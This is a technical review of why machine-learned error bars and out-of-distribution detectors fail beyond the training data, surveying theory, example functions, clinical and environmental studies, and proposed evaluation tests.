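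Training data contain outcomes but no examples of how uncertain a model should be. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) describes a case in which a suitable loss would encourage the right answer, but only if the distribution of the true probabilities is already known. The problem is easier for a coin that one can toss repeatedly than at x = 3, where there are no outcomes at all.

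Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful. In *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, they argue that a single probability distribution can't distinguish having no knowledge from having weak evidence, and they recommend outputs such as sets of distributions. In their tests on CIFAR-10, models of this type separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones better than Bayesian networks and ensembles did. A set may well express ignorance more accurately, but the two-worlds argument applies to it too. A model that starts from complete ignorance and rules out only what the data contradict must still allow every value at x = 3. To rule any out, it has to assume that examples below 1 are informative about x = 3.

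### Learning to recognise unfamiliar inputs

The training data can't reveal the error at x = 3, but they show that x = 3 is outside the training range, so a detector could at least flag it. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines when a detector can learn to do this from in-distribution examples alone.

Their definition of learnable starts with a list of possible worlds, each with its own familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and a set of detectors to choose from. Detection is learnable if some algorithm, given enough familiar examples, gets as close as one likes to the best detector in the set in every world on the list. They prove that when the list contains every possible world, no algorithm can do this, except in trivial cases with no real choice of detector.

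Training data can't reveal errors on unfamiliar inputs partly because those inputs can overlap with familiar ones. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and unfamiliar ones from 0.5 to 1.5. Accepting every input between 0.5 and 1 misses half of the unfamiliar inputs, while flagging every input in that range rejects half of the familiar ones. If 10% of inputs after deployment are unfamiliar, accepting gives an error rate of 5% and flagging gives 45%. If 90% are unfamiliar, the two rates swap. The training data include no unfamiliar inputs, so they can't show which choice is better.

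Detection can also fail when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. Suppose familiar inputs again run from 0 to 1, and the detector has a single cut-off, flagging either everything above it or everything below it. A cut-off at 2 works perfectly if the unfamiliar inputs are near 3, and one at −1 works perfectly if they are near −2. No single cut-off works for both, and the training data are the same in either case, so they can't be used to choose between the two. A detector with two cut-offs would solve this problem.

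*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the paper, states the general condition, called compatibility. A single detector must be able to come arbitrarily close to the best possible performance in every world that shares a given training distribution, on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If the inputs are bounded and the list contains finitely many training distributions, detection is learnable exactly when this condition holds for each of them. The condition applies the two-worlds argument to detectors instead of intervals.

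If unfamiliar inputs can turn up anywhere that familiar ones don't, fully connected ReLU networks can learn to detect them only when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but there are about 10^1888 possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, and the theorem guarantees success only as the amount of training data grows without limit.

If unfamiliar inputs always lie at least some fixed distance from familiar ones, and the input space is closed and bounded, a detector that measures the distance to the nearest training examples succeeds with enough data. Such a gap may exist when a digit classifier receives photographs of textures. It is less likely when a CIFAR-10 classifier receives CIFAR-100 photographs, because the two sets may overlap. Fang and colleagues leave the theory of such cases open, and conclude that nobody should expect one detector to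 work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the existing theory highly pessimistic, given that detection works reasonably well in practice. The definition above requires a single rate of improvement that holds for every world on the list. They show that several negative results become positive if the amount of data needed can vary from world to world, but a user then can't work out in advance how much data is enough.

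### An unfamiliar input can have a correct prediction

Even a perfect detector would not replace an error bar. At x = 3 it would raise the same alarm in both worlds, although a prediction of 3 is right in one and wrong in the other. Earlier examples show that familiarity and accuracy can come in any combination:

| | Prediction about right | Prediction badly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | Most held-back test cases | Normal-looking readings from a sensor that has aged |
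| Unfamiliar input | Risk of death for patients from another hospital database | Formation energy of fluorine compounds, after training without fluorine |

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) criticises detectors for measuring other properties instead of whether an input is out-of-sample. One popular type treats high uncertainty as a sign that an input is out-of-sample. But a classifier trained on cats and dogs should be uncertain about an ordinary photograph in which the animal is half hidden, and it may be certain about a photograph of a fox. Another type uses distance between the network's internal features, but an input can be far from the training data in those features without being out-of-sample. The paper argues that these errors are irreducible because the detectors measure the wrong thing. Larger models, more data, estimates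 of epistemic uncertainty and training on examples of outliers all fail to fix the mismatch.

*CORE* (2026) explains why a detector that uses only class scores can miss strange inputs. The last layer multiplies the features by a matrix, and any part of the features that the matrix maps to zero has no effect on the scores. For example, if the scores depend only on the first of two features, an ordinary photograph with features (5, 0) and a strange one with features (5, 4) get the same scores.

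In *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (2026), Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando show that disagreement among the M networks in an ensemble can add at most log M to the entropy of the prediction, however strange the input is. They took five networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested them on a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 photographs and 20% images of house numbers. The house numbers tended to have higher total entropy, but many of the CIFAR-10 photographs also had high entropy, and the networks did not systematically disagree more about the house numbers.

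Aldomà and colleagues therefore recommend separately estimating how likely an input is under the training distribution. This addresses familiarity directly, although Li and colleagues find that such density models have fundamental limitations of their own. The user at x = 3 would have good reason to distrust the prediction but would still not know how wrong it is.

### Does a model need the right rule?

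Rocha, Dutra and colleagues argue in *Exactness at Inference* that a model can identify where it is right outside its training data only if it uses the correct underlying rule. In their view, an uncertainty estimate added to a fitted network can't do this because the network has no definite hypothesis from which to work out what the data determine.

The main experiment uses the function sin(x² + y²) on a plane. The 1,200 training points were between 1 and 2.2 units from the origin, and the queries between 2.2 and 4. An ensemble of six networks had an average error above 4 on the queries, although the function's values stay between −1 and 1. The networks' disagreement was less than a quarter of their error. Networks built from sine units fit the training data more closely than ReLU networks, with a training loss 10 to 100 times lower, but still had errors of 1.1 to 1.3 at the new radii. Predicting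 zero everywhere would give a typical error of about 0.7.

Rocha and colleagues also searched formulas built from a fixed list of operations and found sin(x² + y²) exactly. Its value repeats whenever x² + y² grows by 2π. At radius 3, for example, x² + y² is 9, so the answer must be the same as where x² + y² is 9 − 2π ≈ 2.72. That is at radius 1.65, which is inside the training data. They call such queries "determined", and 56.3% of the queries were of this kind.

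The determined queries were further from the nearest training point on average than the queries that the training data left open (1.16 against 0.82), and the ensemble's members disagreed more about them (0.78 against 0.57). Distance and disagreement were both worse than guessing at identifying the open queries, with AUCs of 0.31 and 0.33.

The size of this reversal depends on how far out the queries extend. The determined queries lie in two rings, at radii of about 2.70–3.34 and 3.68–4. If the queries had stopped at 3.34, the ranking by distance would have been exactly backwards, and if they had stopped at 3.68, it would have been no better or worse than guessing. Distance never gives the right order on this function, but it would on many others. In world B, for example, the error of the prediction y = x grows steadily with distance from the data, so ranking by distance would give exactly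 the right order.

A more basic objection is that the data determine the answers to the queries only if the function does repeat. Another function could equal sin(x² + y²) up to radius 2.2 and differ beyond it. The search would find the same formula, with the same near-perfect fit, but the formula would be wrong there. Rocha and colleagues accept that what the data determine always depends on the class of rules under consideration, and say that their criterion is not a theorem. Their formula is much more believable than the alternative because it is simple, but a preference for simple rules is also an assumption about the world.

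The task also suited the search unusually well, since the data had no noise and the list of operations included the sine. When the researchers removed the sine, the search still picked one clear winner, but it was wrong. They could tell because the winner's mean squared error was 0.022, far too high for noise-free data. With a noise level of about 0.15 in the measurements, an error of that size would have looked normal.

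One synthetic task shows only that distance and disagreement can both be misleading signs of error, and that someone who has the right rule can sometimes tell. Error bars can still be useful without the rule. Mouli and colleagues' ensemble covered the true solution of the heat equation well outside the training range, although none of its networks contained the equation. A model that is only approximately right can sometimes give a usable range to someone who doesn't need certainty.

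### What an assumption buys

The obvious reply to the two-worlds argument is that scientists usually know something beyond their training data. They may have good reason to believe that a curve is smooth, that a system has a certain symmetry or that energy is conserved, often because other experiments have covered the region in question. World B may therefore be absurd for a particular physical system, even though it is logically possible.

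Smoothness is the mildest of these assumptions, and machine learning needs some version of it even in-sample. Bengs and colleagues note that a dataset usually has at most one outcome at any exact input, so a model can estimate probabilities only by treating nearby inputs as similar. Beyond the data, what smoothness buys depends on how strong a version one assumes. In the two worlds, the data fix a height of 1 and a slope of 1 at x = 1. If the slope can change by at most K per unit of x, then at a distance d beyond the data the curve lies within

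Kd²/2

of the straight line. With K = 1, that is ±0.005 at x = 1.1 and ±2 at x = 3. The table compares several assumptions.

| Assumption beyond x = 1 | Possible values at x = 3 | Includes world B's value of 11? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any | Yes |
| Slope changes by at most 4 per unit | −5 to 11 | Yes, just |
| Slope stays between −2 and 2 | −3 to 5 | No |
| Slope changes by at most 1 per unit | 1 to 5 | No |
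| The line stays straight | 3 | No |

Assuming smoothness therefore constrains the possible error tightly just outside the training range and much more loosely further away. The limit on the slope has to come from somewhere other than the training data, which show a straight line in both cases. A Gaussian process's length scale and prior width also have to come from outside the data.

A known symmetry can hold arbitrarily far from the training data, but only along certain directions in the input space. Rocha and colleagues tested this with the function 1/r², which depends only on the distance r from a centre. They built an ensemble that received r and no information about direction, so it did not have to extrapolate to new angles. At angles absent from training, its error was 0.046, about the same as the 0.049 in-sample. It still had to extrapolate to new distances, where its error was 4.88,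 compared with 2.42 for an ordinary ensemble, and the disagreement among its members was not a reliable guide to the error.

Conservation laws limit what a system can do but don't fully determine what it will do. A frictionless pendulum that starts from rest 0.2 m above its lowest point can never move faster than about 2 m/s, even long after the period covered by any training data. But energy conservation alone doesn't determine where the pendulum will be after an hour. Rocha and colleagues make the same point about Hamiltonian neural networks, whose design guarantees that energy is conserved. The network still has to learn the formula for that energy from training data, so its predicted path can be wrong even though that energy stays constant.

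Theory helps extrapolation most when it supplies a law that fixes the whole relation except for a few constants. If theory says that y is proportional to x, and the training data give a slope of 1 ± 0.05, the prediction at x = 3 is 3 ± 0.15. The error bar grows in proportion to x, and the training data are enough to set its width. But such laws also have limits. A spring's force is proportional to its stretch only up to a point, and measurements of small stretches don't reveal where that point is.

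## How scientists test and read machine-learned error bars

Every interval outside the training range depends on an assumption about how the pattern continues, and a reader who doesn't know this may trust the interval too much. Lagerquist and colleagues write in the abstract introducing their radiation experiment that people generally recognise that machine-learned predictions extrapolate badly, but that "this awareness does not exist" for machine-learned uncertainty. If so, a forecaster might distrust the predicted heating rate for an unusually dense cloud but still trust the narrow error bar around it, although both come from the same network.

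### Evidence for the claim

The claim is the researchers' own judgement, and the abstract cites no survey or interviews to support it. In a later conference abstract, Lagerquist and colleagues add that environmental scientists are excited about uncertainty quantification, but they could be excited about it and still know its limits.

Taken literally, the claim is too strong, because researchers had reported the failure before the abstract appeared in November 2023. Ovadia and colleagues measured it on corrupted photographs, Caldeira and Nord demonstrated it to physicists with a pendulum, and Kahle and Zipoli reported it for models of the forces between atoms. More plausibly, specialists knew about the failure but many users of the methods did not.

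A survey could test this by describing an out-of-sample input and asking scientists how large an error they expect in the prediction and how often they expect a 95% interval to contain the true value. If Lagerquist and colleagues are right, many would expect a large error but still answer "about 95%" to the second question. Without such a survey, the evidence is indirect and comes from teaching materials, published tests, and experiments on how people use displayed confidence.

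### What scientists are told to expect

Lagerquist and Ebert-Uphoff also helped write an earlier guide to UQ for environmental scientists. In it, Haynes and colleagues write that a model "should produce higher uncertainty estimates" for inputs outside its training range. They mean this as a goal, but a hurried reader could take it as a description of what the methods do. They also warn that it is unclear how well, in practice, even Bayesian methods capture epistemic uncertainty, which includes the error from leaving the training range.

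Rosen's *Uncertainty Quantification*, a 2026 course page for astrophysics students, describes a network trained on clusters of 100 to 1,000 stars and used on a cluster of 5,000. The network predicts a core radius of 0.8 parsecs (a parsec is about 3.3 light years), but the true value is 2.5. With uncertainty quantification (UQ), Rosen writes, the network would predict 0.8 ± 2.0, with "huge error bars", and the student would know not to trust it. A review question near the end of the page gives the ensemble's prediction for a cluster of the same size as 0.8 ± 0.1 and asks why ensembles might be overconfident in extrapolation. With a true value of 2.5, the first prediction misses by 0.85 standard deviations and the second by 17. The page presents only the wide error bars as the normal result of using UQ.

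Rosen also compares an ensemble to five scientists who each fit a model to the same data, and whose agreement is a reason for confidence. The comparison is good if the scientists bring different knowledge to the problem. If they share the same training and method, they can agree for the same bad reason, as the members of a deep ensemble often do.

In the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro writes that students should expect a model's epistemic uncertainty to be higher outside the training set and can use this property to evaluate the model. An early figure shows the property in a network trained on part of a sine curve, but a later chapter reproduces the results of Ovadia and colleagues and concludes that uncertainty quantification methods fail under severe distribution shift. In another example from the notes, researchers progressively blurred a photograph of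 a bridge in Kyoto and asked the language model Claude where it was taken. Claude's answer changed from the correct bridge to just Kyoto and finally to Lake Como in Italy, but its stated confidence stayed between 60% and 90%.

NVIDIA's *Uncertainty Quantification*, a guide to the company's tools for physics surrogates, explains that the spread of an ensemble or of Monte Carlo dropout doesn't measure distance from the training inputs, so it can stay narrow on an unfamiliar input. The guide recommends Gaussian processes for measuring distance, but warns that a common preparation step, dividing each input's feature vector by its own length, can undermine that measurement. The division puts all the features on the same scale but removes differences in length, and an unusual length is often the strongest sign that an input is unfamiliar. For example, the feature vectors (3, 4) and (30, 40) both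 become (0.6, 0.8), so the Gaussian process can't distinguish them.

In an explainer for nontechnical readers from the policy institute CSET, Rudner and Toner also warn that distribution shift makes uncertainty hard to quantify, much as it makes accuracy hard to guarantee. These examples show that a scientist could learn to expect wide error bars from one source and learn that they fail from another, or from a later page of the same one. They don't show how common each message is.

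### How researchers test their error bars

*Artificial intelligence uncertainty quantification in radiotherapy applications* (Wahid, Kaffey and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 56 studies, half of them on contouring (outlining tumours and organs on scans). For testing, 55% used a separate set of patients from a single internal source, and only 7%, or about four studies, used several external datasets. Most studies used uncertainty to flag predictions likely to be wrong, and only a few examined whether it could identify out-of-sample patients.

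*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Lechuga López, Elsharief and colleagues, 2025) gives a different hospital as an example of an out-of-distribution setting. A test on patients from the original hospital can't show how the error bars will behave at the new one.

The test sets were also small, with a median of 25 patients. Suppose a model's 95% intervals really cover only 85% of patients. In about a quarter of random samples of 25, they would still cover at least 23 patients, so the model could easily appear well calibrated. A type of patient that makes up 2% of the population would be missing from 60% of such samples.

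de Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications*, reviewed 53 papers, mostly about electrical signals from the brain, heart, eyes and muscles. They describe a benchmark that damages existing recordings by clipping the signal, removing segments or adding background noise from television news. They consider it useful but limited to shifts that are simple to simulate. More realistic tests would include new people, rare combinations of illnesses and unusual recording faults.

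Success with artificial noise may not carry over to recordings from new patients. Noise hides the patterns that a classifier relies on, which can lower its confidence. A new patient's recording may be clean and contain familiar patterns that mean something different in that patient, so the classifier's confidence may not fall.

Both reviews cover research published no later than early 2024, but researchers still use in-sample testing. *An evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods and measures* (MacRae, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2026) tested networks that predict side effects, survival and tumour control after radiotherapy for head and neck cancer. All 1,545 patient records came from one hospital in Groningen, the Netherlands. The study held back some of these patients for "independent validation", and their recorded characteristics did not differ significantly from those of the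 other patients.

Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles did well on this test. When MacRae and colleagues removed the half of the patients with the most uncertain predictions, the accuracy of the network that predicts swallowing problems rose from 80% to over 90%. The study doesn't establish how such networks will behave for patients unlike those in the training data, although MacRae and colleagues write that clinicians hesitate to use the networks partly because they don't know this.

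### Testing habits and beliefs

Researchers who test their error bars in-sample don't necessarily expect them to work elsewhere. Valdenegro-Toro co-wrote the Groningen study, and the lecture notes warn clearly about severe shift, so ignorance can't explain the choice of test there. Limited access to data may be a better explanation. Wahid and colleagues mention that European data protection law makes it harder to reuse patient data for research.

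If most published tests are in-sample, most published results will show error bars working fairly well, and scientists who haven't seen them fail may assume they work everywhere.

The term "epistemic uncertainty" may add to the confusion, because it can mean either the gaps in what a model has learned or the number the model outputs as its uncertainty. Wahid and colleagues give the example of a contouring model that was trained on few salivary gland cancers and may draw poor contours for them "with high epistemic uncertainty". In the first sense, this is true almost by definition. In the second, it is a prediction about the model's behaviour that may well be false. A reader can easily accept the sentence in the first sense and later remember it as a claim about the model's output.

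### Why good in-sample calibration says so little

Overall coverage is a weighted average of the coverage in each regime, meaning each kind of case, such as one hospital's patients or one range of cloud densities. If a regime makes up a share w of the test set and overall coverage is C, coverage in that regime could be as low as

1 − (1 − C)/w

or zero if this is negative. The lowest value occurs when all the misses fall in that one regime. The table shows the result for an overall coverage of 95%.

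| Regime's share of the test set | Lowest possible coverage in that regime |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 75% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 5% or less | 0% |

Intervals can therefore achieve a perfect overall result and still fail completely in a regime that makes up one case in twenty. If the test set has no cases from that regime, as with most of the shifts in this report, even 100% overall coverage puts no limit on how badly the intervals can fail there. A larger test set from the same source measures C more precisely but doesn't change this.

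In-sample calibration is still worth checking. Many models are used mainly on familiar cases, and if the error bars are wrong there, users have little reason to trust the error bars on unfamiliar ones.

### How people use displayed confidence

A miscalibrated error bar does harm only if people act on it. Suppose a person is right 65% of the time and follows an AI's advice whenever its stated confidence is above 65%. The AI is right on 80% of one half of the cases and 50% of the other half. If its confidence is calibrated, the person follows it on the first half, ignores it on the second, and is right 72.5% of the time overall. If the AI overstates its confidence by 20 points, the person follows it in every case, and if it understates its confidence by as much, the person ignores it in every case. Either way the person is right 65% of the time, the same as without the advice.

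*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports two experiments in which overconfident AI led participants to accept wrong advice (misuse) and underconfident AI led them to reject correct advice (disuse). Because of disuse, participants in the first experiment gained an estimated 9 points less accuracy from the underconfident AI's advice than from a calibrated AI's (95% confidence interval about 5 to 13). In the second experiment, the estimate was 6 points.

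Participants in the first experiment found it hard to notice that the AI's confidence was miscalibrated. In the second, the researchers told participants how well calibrated it was. This helped them recognise the problem, but they trusted the miscalibrated AI less and rejected more of its correct advice, so their decisions were no better overall. A general warning that error bars fail out-of-sample could have a similar effect if it doesn't help scientists tell which error bars to distrust.

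These experiments tested confidence scores shown to people making decisions with an AI's help, so they are only indirect evidence about how scientists read error bars. Distribution shift may also be a harder case, because users have good reason to trust error bars that have been reliable on hundreds of familiar inputs, and the error bars may look the same when they stop being reliable.

There is less evidence from professional use. De Jong and colleagues found 14 papers that intended a person to read the uncertainty, but none connected it to a thorough study of how different ways of presenting uncertainty affect readers. They also question the common plan of passing uncertain cases to a doctor, because the doctor may find the same cases difficult. Lechuga López and colleagues write that uncertainty quantification isn't yet common in clinical applications, which limits opportunities to observe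 its use.

### Error bars that measure something else

Scientists can also misread an error bar that is correct for its original purpose. *On the Need to Align Intent and Implementation in Uncertainty Quantification* (Trivedi and Nord, 2025) calls this "construct drift", calculating uncertainty about one thing and using it to support a conclusion about another. For example, the variance from a Bayesian neural network measures how much its predictions vary across plausible weights. A physicist who reads it as the total uncertainty about a physical quantity leaves out errors that the weights don't represent, such as those from a badly calibrated instrument or an inaccurate simulator.

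Trivedi and Nord call the problem widespread and support this with examples rather than a count, so their paper doesn't show how often the mistake occurs. In one example, intervals for battery lifetime can be calibrated on held-back data and still fail to account for how conditions drift once the batteries are in use.

NVIDIA's guide describes a similar problem with simulations that have no randomness. A network trained on them can still output a "noise" variance, but this variance measures the part of the simulation that the network failed to fit. It is like the bias that Jiménez and colleagues found hidden in aleatoric estimates.

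### Better tests

Trivedi and Nord recommend testing beyond data from the training distribution. One way is to withhold a whole regime from both training and calibration, then measure coverage on it. In the steel study by Volkov and colleagues, coverage fell much further when they withheld whole data sources than when they withheld families of steel, so someone who plans to use a model on data from a new laboratory should withhold laboratories. They should not also use the withheld regime to choose between models, because a model chosen for doing well on it will probably do less well on the next regime.

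Where a simulator exists, Trivedi and Nord suggest using it to change conditions deliberately and observe how the uncertainty responds. De Jong and colleagues similarly recommend creating out-of-distribution data to check that epistemic uncertainty rises. But a rise alone is a weak test, since the uncertainty can rise much less than the error. NVIDIA's guide therefore recommends a growth ratio:

(uncertainty on unfamiliar data / uncertainty on familiar data) / (error on unfamiliar data / error on familiar data)

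A ratio of 1 means uncertainty grew in step with error, and a lower ratio means it grew less than error. For the estate cars tested by Tangsali and colleagues, the ratio was about 0.84 for the Gaussian process, 0.87 for dropout and 0.82 for the ensemble. All three methods would pass a test that required only that uncertainty rise. The ensemble's uncertainty rose the most, but its ratio was the lowest because its error rose even more.

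The growth ratio is still 1 if the error bars are half the right width on both familiar and unfamiliar data, so it cannot detect this error. Measuring coverage separately in each regime would reveal it, and Trivedi and Nord recommend reporting coverage this way for problems where the boundaries between regimes matter. Each regime then needs enough cases. If the true coverage is 95%, the measured coverage will typically be off by about 2 percentage points with 100 cases and about 4 with 25.

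Trivedi and Nord also ask researchers to state what they are estimating, which decision it will inform, what kind of uncertainty they report and what justifies it. For a radiation surrogate, the estimate might be the heating rate that the physical model would calculate, and the decision might be whether to run that model instead. The justification could be a measured coverage of 94% on ordinary profiles and 70% on profiles with clouds of 2 to 3 g of water per cubic metre, and a statement that nobody has tested the error bars on denser clouds. A forecaster who meets a cloud with 5 g per cubic metre would then know that the error bar is untested for it.
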